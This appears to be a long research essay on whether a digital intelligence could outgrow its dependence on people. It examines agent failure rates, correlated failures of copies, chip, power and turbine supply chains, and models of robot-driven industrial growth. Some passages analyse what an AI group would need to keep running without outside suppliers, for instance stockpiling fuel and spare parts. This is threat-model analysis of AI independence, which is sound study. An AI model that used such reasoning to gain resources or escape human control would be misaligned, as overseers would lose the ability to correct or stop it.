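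Agents do worse on the tasks that AI researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools.

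How much these failures slow a group down depends on whether anyone can spot them. If a quick test shows whether the result is right, and attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. Checking also helps within a long task. An agent that performs 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, gets through all of them only 37% of the time. If it can check each step and repeat only the ones that fail, it finishes after about 101 steps on average, counting repeats.

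Some work can't be tested quickly. Faisal reports that METR asked AI systems to design evaluations for its own research, and that its staff judged none of them good enough, although one system came close. A research group that can't tell good plans from bad ones may waste months and computing power on a bad one.

### Does success have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By the same rule, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task would complete a 400-hour project about one time in a thousand.

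The rule fitted METR's early results fairly well, but it predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. OpenAI's figures don't fit well either. The October success rate was 46%, so the rule predicts 21% (46% squared) for tasks twice as long, but the agents managed 35%.

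In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gave up the hypothesis that the risk of failure is constant. A statistical model that allowed the risk to change showed it falling during the task for every AI system, and falling even faster for people. For a given 50% horizon, a falling risk means that agents succeed more often at very long tasks than they would under a constant risk, but that the tasks they can do with near-perfect reliability are shorter. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under a constant risk and about two minutes under a risk that falls as fast as Ord describes. Ord adds that another curve fits the data equally well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so nobody knows how long a task agents can do with the reliability that much useful work requires.

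The risk may also only appear to fall. Suppose an agent's risk is constant within every task but much higher in some tasks than in others. The long tasks that it completes will mostly be low-risk ones, so its success rate will fall more slowly than Ord's rule predicts, as it would if the risk fell during each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot be used to tell these two cases apart. Repeated attempts at the same task can be, given some assumptions. Zhao found no AI system whose repeated attempts showed a falling risk, and for five leading systems in METR's older data, the repeated attempts were evidence against it.

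Those assumptions can't be checked with METR's data. Even if they hold, the results could mean either that errors build up during a task or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives some evidence that difficulty and time don't rise evenly together. It found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So it is unclear how much work an AI group could do unsupervised before its own mistakes stopped it, but the amount has been growing quickly.

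### Copies that fail together

Spare copies protect a digital mind less well if they tend to fail together. Suppose two copies at separate sites are each down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from a fault they share, both will be down for more than nine hours a year, and adding a thousand more copies with the same fault would hardly reduce that.

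Shared faults are common in both hardware and software. During Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a single bug in the storage drives' built-in software left a growing number of them unable to save anything. AI agents share weaknesses too. Zhao notes that when METR gave the same system the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. OpenAI's older GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and failed every time on another third.

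Copying is therefore a weaker protection against mistakes than against power cuts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But if the agent always fails at a third of the tasks, it can't complete more than 67% of them, however many times it tries. If a group used several different AI systems, they would probably fail at fewer of the same tasks, but the group would lose some efficiency.

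Two outages in 2025 show how shared faults can overwhelm automated services. On October 20, a large part of Amazon's cloud computing service failed. Amazon traced the problem to a timing error between automated programs, which deleted the internet address of a database that many of its other services relied on. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. By then, another system had so many server records to renew that the renewals timed out before it could finish them. Engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of that system, and customers could not start new virtual machines normally until the afternoon.

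On December 20, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo had enough remote help for an ordinary day, but it said the blackout led to so many requests at once that the answers came late.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

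In 1998 Vinge himself suggested a way that breakdowns might prevent a singularity altogether. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the rule that whatever can go wrong will, and the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each thousandfold increase in power would add only the same fixed amount to what software could do. Attempts to build larger systems would keep ending in disaster. Vinge did not claim this was true, and he admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness".

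He did suggest watching how programmers build software. If they kept engineering it to behave predictably, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, a singularity was more likely. By this test, the Counterpoint looks doubtful in 2026. Developers now train their most capable systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and the same system may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

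The logarithmic law itself is harder to judge because the result depends on the scale used to measure capability. Naam reports that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI systems, have corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If each doubling of hardware added five points, the index would fit the Counterpoint, but the length of tasks AI could complete would double each time. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If that is right, the Counterpoint can't be tested until someone chooses and defends a definition of effectiveness.

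Hardware alone doesn't determine progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores for Anthropic's AI systems had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. This doesn't refute Vinge's law, which limits only the best possible software, because Anthropic's systems may have been far below that limit.

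A logarithmic law would not necessarily prevent a runaway process either. Let S be the effectiveness of software and H the power of hardware, with S = ln H. If hardware grows by a fixed percentage each year, S rises linearly. But if better software also speeds up hardware growth, so that H′/H = cS, then S′ = cS and S grows exponentially.

### What would make an interruption last

Most of the failures described so far delay a group without erasing what it has learned. If progress is proportional to useful time, a group that would double its capability every 3.6 months without breakdowns will double it every four months if it loses a tenth of its time to them. With only 44% useful time, it would still double its capability in a little over eight months. Breakdowns could stop such a group for good only if they erased progress as fast as the group made it or prevented the group from recovering.

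Recovery can fail because repairs create more work than they finish, as happened with Amazon's server records. Amazon's engineers fixed this by turning requests away, which a group can do only if part of its system still responds to commands. Recovery can also fail because no uncorrupted copy is left. Backups on three continents protect a company from a fire, but a corrupted value can enter all of them before anyone notices. Keeping old copies protects against this, though restoring one means repeating all the work done since it was made. Losing even a month's work would only delay the group, unless the same fault returned after each recovery.

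The people or programs that carry out repairs may also be unavailable. If an AI system maintains the software it runs on, an error in that system can disable the repairer too, and someone outside has to restart it. Physical repairs can also require outside help, even when the AI is working well. A program can identify a dead drive within seconds, but unless it controls a suitable robot, a technician has to walk to the machine and replace the drive with a spare that somebody else made. A shortage of technicians for a weekend would hardly matter. If they stayed away for good, or the supply of spares or electricity stopped, faults that a restart can't fix would accumulate until the cluster was too small to do the work.

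## What does digital intelligence still need from everyone else?

Besides technicians, spare parts and electricity, a cluster depends on miners, toolmakers, chip factories, grid companies, builders and lenders on several continents, who must all do their work before anyone can switch it on. For some of these jobs, there are only one, two or three firms to choose from.

In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. At that rate, a data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would cost $40 billion to $50 billion, or five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station of the same size.

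### Chips

An AI processor combines logic chips, which do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply them with data. To print the finest circuits, factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to rough figures in closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned market analysis, Japan supplies more than 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, and two South Korean firms supply about 88% of high-bandwidth memory. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, controls about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips.

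The stage that limits production is not always the most concentrated one. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic production, but more than 90% of both high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to logic. AI companies could get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they had hardly anyone to outbid for this memory or packaging.

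Packaging has since become easier to get. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the newsletter techsoda, cites a projection that TSMC's shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory is still scarce. Its price rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027, because a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. The world makes enough high-bandwidth memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year, so filling the one-gigawatt data centre would use two weeks of global output.

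Chip factories also need helium to cool their equipment and keep it free of contamination, and they have no equally good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants and partly closed the shipping route. Taiwan and South Korea had been buying more than half of theirs from the Gulf. Chip makers kept producing through a few months without this major supplier by drawing on stocks and buying from others, according to the IEA. Losing the only supplier of a machine would be harder to work around.

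### Power, cooling and construction

Data centres need transformers to lower grid electricity to a voltage their equipment can use. Manufacturers usually build large ones to order from copper and a special electrical steel. The wait for a transformer rose from about six months to more than two years over a four-year period, according to a Johns Hopkins University study reported in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). The study projects that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030 if demand stays high, and about 25% short if a trade disruption cuts materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70%. Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the electrical steel, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

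Gas turbines take even longer to arrive. The average wait in the United States is six years, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*, though smaller turbines arrive in 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens had a backlog of almost 70 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Together, these backlogs equal nearly three years of the world's turbine production. Large turbines also need scarce metals such as rhenium, hafnium and yttrium for their alloys and coatings.

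Crews can build a data centre in one to two years, but in many places it then waits five to ten years for a grid connection. Local opposition can also hold up construction. It blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count that the IEA cites.

The crews also have to install unusual cooling and electrical equipment. By 2027 a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Power demand changes abruptly because thousands of processors start and stop together. In one block of a data centre, it went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. That is far too fast for a gas turbine to follow, so operators add batteries to absorb such jumps.

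A long wait doesn't by itself give suppliers much power over a rich customer. Waits for transformers and turbines have grown because demand rose faster than factory capacity, and a buyer can shorten its own wait by paying more. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Tuddenham that transformers will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", which will often be a data centre company rather than a small utility. But paying more doesn't free a buyer from depending on ASML, because no other company sells the machine.

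### Customers and investors

Digital intelligence also needs money from outside investors. The IEA reports that leading data centre companies planned to spend $715 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than the American energy sector invested in 2024. This would use almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing heavily. The agency expects data centres to need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, far more than AI companies can raise on their own.

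Running a finished data centre costs much less than building one. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a low industrial price in states such as Texas, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $530 million a year, or just over 1% of what the data centre cost to build. Staff, repairs and taxes are extra. A group that lost its investors' confidence might therefore keep its existing computers running for years on a modest income, but it could not buy many more.

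### The price of making chips alone

A country that wanted to stop depending on foreign chip makers would have to reproduce the whole supply chain, including ASML's machines and Japan's chemicals. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimates what would happen if every major region had a complete chip industry large enough to meet its own demand at the time. The regions would together need at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment, and chip prices would rise by 35% to 65%.

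The estimate predates the AI boom, so meeting today's demand would cost more. But $1 trillion is only about a quarter of what the IEA expects data centres to cost over five years. If money were the main obstacle, a rich country could probably overcome it.

Technical know-how is harder to replace. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips. It concludes that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. For illustration, it assumes that ending trade would cut every country's output to a third.

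How much such a loss matters depends on how fast the economy grows afterwards. Recovering from a third of the original output would take 37 years at 3% annual growth, but only 19 months if output doubled every year. Forethought argues that a country growing that fast might think the sacrifice small and worthwhile. But this assumes that rapid growth continues after the break. If the growth came from AI running on imported chips, losing those chips could end it. A gradual separation, which Forethought considers more plausible than a sudden one, would avoid much of this problem by letting the country build its own factories while still importing.

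### If new supply stopped

If a group that already owned a large cluster could buy nothing more, some processors would still be on their way, because factories make the logic chips about 16 weeks before the finished processors ship. But packaging and memory plants would have to keep working to finish them, and the industry's memory stocks had fallen to about three weeks' worth by late 2025.

After that, the cluster would shrink as processors failed. If a tenth of the remaining processors failed each year, half would be left after about six and a half years. In practice, Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted once per 5.8 years of GPU time. GPUs must have failed permanently less often than that, because many interruptions came from software, networks or faults that a restart could fix.

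| Assumption | Share lost each year | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of GPUs fail each year | 10% | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| Every Llama 3 interruption destroys one GPU | 16% | 4.0 years | 13 years |
| One in three interruptions destroys a GPU | 5.6% | 12 years | 40 years |

The second row is close to a worst case for hardware of that age. The third is only an example, since we can't tell from the interruption count how many GPUs engineers eventually repaired. Neither row accounts for wear, because the run was short. A processor may become much less reliable in its tenth year.

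Losing half the processors would not necessarily halve what the group could do, because its software could improve. The IEA cites research finding that the computing power language models need for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued for six and a half years, each surviving processor could do several hundred times as much. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers achieved that rate while their supply of computing power was growing. But to maintain its capability, the group would only need software improvements that offset a 10% annual loss of processors.

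Electricity is a more urgent problem. Batteries typically last minutes, and backup generators often run out of fuel within a few days. A grid needs control room operators and repair crews every day, and a private gas plant needs somebody to keep gas flowing through the pipeline. If cooling fails, even working processors have to shut down within minutes. Without these workers, a cluster could shut down within a week, long before the six years it would take for half its chips to fail.

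Digital intelligence would need spare parts and repair crews even if its fuel kept coming. Gas turbines that get regular maintenance are still available for only 85% to 95% of the year. The Vanguard USA reports that the industry already has too few repair engineers, and that many turbines installed around 2000 now need major overhauls. Transformers usually last for decades, but Dvorkin warns in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that those kept past their service life fail more often. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs can lose a few at a time and stay mostly working, but one burnt-out transformer can cut off tens of thousands of working GPUs. A site with two main transformers has only one left after the first failure.

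Skilled people could make the remaining equipment last much longer. They could strip failed servers for parts, move the best processors to the best-cooled part of the building, and shut down some turbines to save them for later. Without such people, or robots able to replace them, a failed fan or power supply could leave a whole server idle even when another failed machine nearby had the part it needed. A group that wanted to survive a long break in supply would therefore do better to store fuel, transformers and spare fans than to buy more GPUs.

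### Limits that apply to everyone

Benford's fourth claim concerns the laws of physics, which would limit those ahead without making them depend on anyone else. No one controls these laws the way a factory controls who can buy its transformers. The same limits apply to those trying to catch up.

The physical limits of computing are also a long way off. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), estimates that today's circuits switch about 100,000 times more slowly than the limit for ordinary matter. That limit is roughly a million billion changes of state per second. Above it, each change would take enough energy to break chemical bonds, and the computer would fall apart. In theory, a one-kilogram computer could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but its matter would have to be in a state like that of the universe just after the Big Bang.

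Data centres are not close to using all the available energy either. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Sunlight delivers about three million times as much power to the Earth, and Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the planet. People would run short of solar panels, land and transformers long before they ran short of sunlight. Heat may become a constraint sooner, because all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat that has to be removed from the building.

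Communication speed, however, is already near its limit. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message takes roughly a tenth of a second to go halfway around the world. A processor running at a billion cycles per second completes nearly 100 million cycles in that time. Light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond, so very fast computation has to be small and localized, as Sandberg explains.

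A digital mind that had to think as one very fast system could not spread itself across several continents, so it would depend on one building and its power supply. Copies elsewhere could take over after a failure, but they could not form a single fast mind with the original. Fast thinking would also make the outside world seem slower. To a mind running a thousand times as fast as a person's, a two-year wait for an electrical transformer would feel like two thousand years. It could use the time to plan, but planning would not bring the transformer sooner.

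### Attempts to buy less from outside

To avoid waiting for the grid, many American developers plan to generate electricity on site, mostly from natural gas. The IEA counts more than 75 GW of such projects, but satellite images covering 50 GW showed that construction had not begun on three-quarters of that capacity by February 2026. Because turbines break down and need maintenance, supplying a steady gigawatt takes 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbine capacity, or more. The extra turbines protect against independent failures but not against a fault in the one pipeline that supplies them all. With turbines available 85% of the time, the electricity would cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, at least three times as much as the cheapest American grid power.

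On-site power mostly replaces one set of suppliers with another. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid plants need many of the same scarce parts as plants that supply the grid, particularly for generation. An operator with its own off-grid plant can do without a grid company's approval but still needs a turbine maker, a gas supplier and mechanics.

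Developers who can't wait for new turbines buy old ones. Reuters describes brokers searching the world for used machines and firms converting retired jet engines. In April 2026 the AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, with a combined output of 650 megawatts. Buying used equipment avoids the factory waiting list for a while, but the stock is limited, some machines have unclear maintenance histories, and all of them need parts that somebody else makes.

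Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia and can save money and give them more control. But they still need TSMC's factories and South Korean memory as much as before. Epoch AI counts both among the four companies that used nearly all the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and their chips use the same generations of manufacturing technology as Nvidia's.

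Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there are no neighbours and no wait for a grid connection. Google announced in 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites carrying its chips by early 2027. A one-gigawatt orbital data centre would need about three square kilometres of solar panels if they converted a quarter of sunlight into electricity. Because a vacuum carries no heat away, it would also need about one square kilometre of radiators, assuming they ran near room temperature and gave off heat from both sides.

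An orbital data centre would avoid the turbine shortage but would still need chips, memory and panels made on Earth. It would also need rockets and ground stations, and no technician would be on hand to replace a failed drive. If a tenth of its processors failed each year, the operator would have to launch that many replacements annually to maintain its capacity.

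## Could machines build and maintain their own supply?

Vinge's reply to Benford implies that superhuman minds would soon do without these suppliers by making everything themselves. Together, the world's industries already make all of their own equipment. The one input they can't manufacture is human workers. If robots replaced those workers, a calculation published in 2026 suggests that industrial output could double about every year. But people would have to build and run the first generation of robot factories, so Vinge's "soon" depends on how long that takes.

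### Closure

John von Neumann, the mathematician who first worked seriously on self-copying machines, imagined one in a "sea" of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape to pick out parts and join them into a second machine, then copies the tape for the new machine without interpreting it. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself. Some people had thought self-copying impossible because a machine containing a full description of itself would also need a description of the description, and so on for ever.

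The main difficulty is getting spare parts. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory for the Moon that would have to make its own. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would grow and copy itself using lunar soil. Robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and workshops would turn them into parts. The central problem was closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make without outside supply.

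Freitas and Zachary (1981) also list information as a requirement, since somebody or something has to control the work. Operators on Earth could control it remotely, but then the factory would still depend on people even though it copied itself physically. AGI could provide most of the information, but not the matter or energy.

Freitas and Zachary report that earlier studies of manufacturing in space found 90% to 96% closure achievable, meaning that a factory could make that share of its own machinery by mass. They call the rest "vitamin parts", which are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 90% closure, each imported ton supports 10 tons of new machinery. At 96% it supports 25 tons, and at 99% it supports 100. But imports have to grow as fast as the factory. Freitas and Zachary calculate that if every machine helped to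 build the next, the factory could be making about a million tons a year after ten years. At 96% closure, it would then need 40,000 tons of deliveries from Earth every year. If Earth sent only four tons a year, the factory could add only 100 tons of machinery a year, however large it had become.

The last few per cent are the hardest because each missing part may require new machines, which contain parts that the factory can't make either. A lathe can turn thousands of different shafts and screws, so one more kind of shaft requires no new machine. But a computer chip requires a lithography machine, which requires near-perfect mirrors, which require polishing and measuring equipment that the factory may need for nothing else. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends if making each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind, and otherwise never ends. Starting from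 1,000 kinds of parts, an average of 0.5 leads to 2,000 kinds in all, 0.9 leads to 10,000 and 0.99 leads to 100,000. A small difference in design can therefore change the number of kinds of parts tenfold.

For this reason, *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats nearly complete closure, including every tool needed to make the parts, as the most critical requirement. However, maintaining a factory is much easier than multiplying it. If a tenth of the 100-ton seed wore out each year and 4% of the replacements had to come from Earth, the factory would need only 400 kilograms of vitamin parts a year, so a four-ton stockpile would last ten years. A group that wanted only to keep its equipment running could manage for a long time with incomplete closure, as long as it had stockpiled these parts beforehand.

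### Robots that build robots

Some factories already run almost without staff. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisors, according to Freitas and Zachary. It expected that within five years it would need less than a tenth of the usual workforce for the same output. Since 2001, FANUC has run a "dark factory" near Mount Fuji in which robots assemble other robots day and night, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025).

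The dark factory resembles von Neumann's machine, and it too depends on a supply of parts. Assembly is a late step in making a robot, and the metal, chips and electricity still come from outside. FANUC can automate assembly because it makes the same products repeatedly in a building designed for the purpose. Repairing an old transformer in the rain involves neither that repetition nor a purpose-built setting. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but programmers had to specify every movement in advance.

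AI is starting to remove that limitation. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. They learn from recordings of people operating the machines remotely. These are real advances in dexterity, but they are weak evidence that a robot could install a turbine blade, because both tasks involve light objects and mistakes that are easy to fix, such as dropping a shirt.

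Production of humanoid robots is small compared with what an automated economy would need. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimated that fewer than 100,000 had ever been made. Epoch AI thought that production of 5 million to 15 million a year was plausible in 2030, but only if demand rose extremely fast. Even 5 million in one year would be at least 50 times the total made up to 2025.

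Prices for humanoid robots vary widely because the robots differ in size and capability. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But in his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because they are made in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. He expects mass production to lower the cost, since a humanoid uses much the same materials and components as a car. That is a reasonable expectation for the robot's body, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet buy a robot, at any price, that does everything a maintenance worker does.

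### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder asks how fast industry could expand if such robots existed. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do, but that no other technology improves.

A toy economy in which machines make machines without human help illustrates the principle. Each $100 worth of machines makes $90 worth of new ones a year, while $20 worth wears out. The stock therefore grows at 70% a year, and because new machines start making others immediately, it doubles in almost exactly one year. Maintaining the stock without growth would take $20 of the $90, or 22% of output. If the owners consumed half of the remaining $70, doubling would take two years.

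Delays before new machines start work also slow growth. The toy economy would double in 1.4 years with a six-month wait and in 1.7 years with a one-year wait. But if each machine needed a human operator, and the number of operators grew by 1% a year, extra machines would stand idle and output would take about 70 years to double. Binder argues that today's economy is in this position. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out, because there would be nobody to work in many extra factories.

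A real economy makes thousands of goods that depend on one another. Binder's calculation has four steps:

1. He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity and ore. The technical version uses 398 of these industries.
2. He adds the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and the rate at which they wear out. He also includes the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry uses.
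3. He replaces human labour with robots and computers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees and, at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. A $425,000 share of a data centre replaces the thinking of about 130 people.
4. He finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. Von Neumann had worked out how to do this.

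To write the last step as an equation, let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, let A be the goods used up, D the worn-out equipment replaced and K the equipment held. If nobody consumes anything, all output either replaces used-up goods and worn-out equipment or becomes new equipment, so x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where g is the growth rate. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow at the maximum rate without shortages. The toy economy has a single good, with A = 0, D = 0.2/0.9 and K = 1/0.9, so g = 0.7.

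The American economy could double in 1.2 years with factories running at their present hours. The table shows Binder's results for factories that run day and night, stopping only for maintenance. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
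| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's article summarises this as a doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. It gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of its output. The results don't depend much on using American data. His less detailed figures for other rich countries range from about a year for France to 1.8 years for Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable.

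In an economy growing this fast, construction and machinery together would rise from about 6% of output today to 37%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4%, and data centres for 0.5%.

The price of robots matters more than these small shares might suggest. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but his own technical figures don't support this very well. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18 for factories running day and night, and from 1.2 years to 2.1 at present hours. These are large increases, though growth would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

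Binder considers his main estimate conservative because it copies methods designed around human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling could take only four to eight months if robot factories chose the existing methods that suited them best. They could, for example, do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, a machine that lasted 30 years would wear out in an economy about a billion times larger, so most of its durability would be wasted. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less machinery. Binder is confident that offices could go, but much less sure how far engineers could cut the cost of equipment.

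### Starting from today's economy

The maximum rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few steelworks and machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from today's mix to the right one while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

Machinery and metals output could double within months, because the country now makes so little compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity would be the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect, and because building power stations takes a lot of equipment. With factories running at their present hours, utilities would take about four years to double their output and only about two more to double it again.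 Running factories day and night would cut the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays would bring it back to about four. Even if only 30% of output went into investment and everything took a year to build, the first doubling would take less than seven years.

Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save at most a few months, since most of those buildings are in use. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

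In a simpler model in the same part of the series, the size of the starting investment matters little. Investors put a share of national income into a separate, fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. The industry takes about five years to match the rest of the economy if they contribute 13% of income, and about twelve if they contribute 0.1%. The larger contribution is 130 times the smaller, but an industry that doubles roughly every year makes up that difference in about seven doublings.

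This result supports Vinge's argument, because a group would not need to control a large part of the economy to outgrow it. But the model assumes that an industry of any size can make everything it needs. With investment of 0.1%, the new industry would at first be far too small to support its own chip factories, so it would have to buy chips from the old economy for years.

### A first stage that needs people

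Binder's model starts when the technology to automate every job is already mature. In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of an "industrial explosion", their term for a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who do the physical labour. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

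The threefold gain from better management looks too high. Forethought gets it from the gap between top and average firms. Binder's technical series also looks at this gap among American manufacturing plants, where a plant in the top tenth produces roughly 50% more than the average from the same inputs. Binder treats only about a third of the variation between plants as something AI could remove. The rest reflects things such as location, pricing and measurement errors. On those figures, better management would raise output from the same inputs by less than a fifth. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but a tenfold increase would probably require a lot of new equipment as well as better instructions.

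However large the gain, a digital intelligence in the first stage would build its own infrastructure, as Vinge predicted, but would depend entirely on people to do the physical work. It would need more electricians, miners and machinists than AI companies need now, because it would be trying to produce much more.

In the second stage, robots replace those workers. Forethought expects the change to be gradual, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage. Eventually a group of factories could make all the machines it uses, although no single robot could copy itself. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots would then double about once a year. Its simplest check compares the value American manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The ratio is about a half, which suggests a doubling time of two years before allowing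 for factories that run at night and AI that manages them better. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth would speed up if experience made robots cheaper. Forethought expects robots to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in number, and the first doubling took a year, then the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so growth would have to meet some limit before then, as with the equation x′ = kx².

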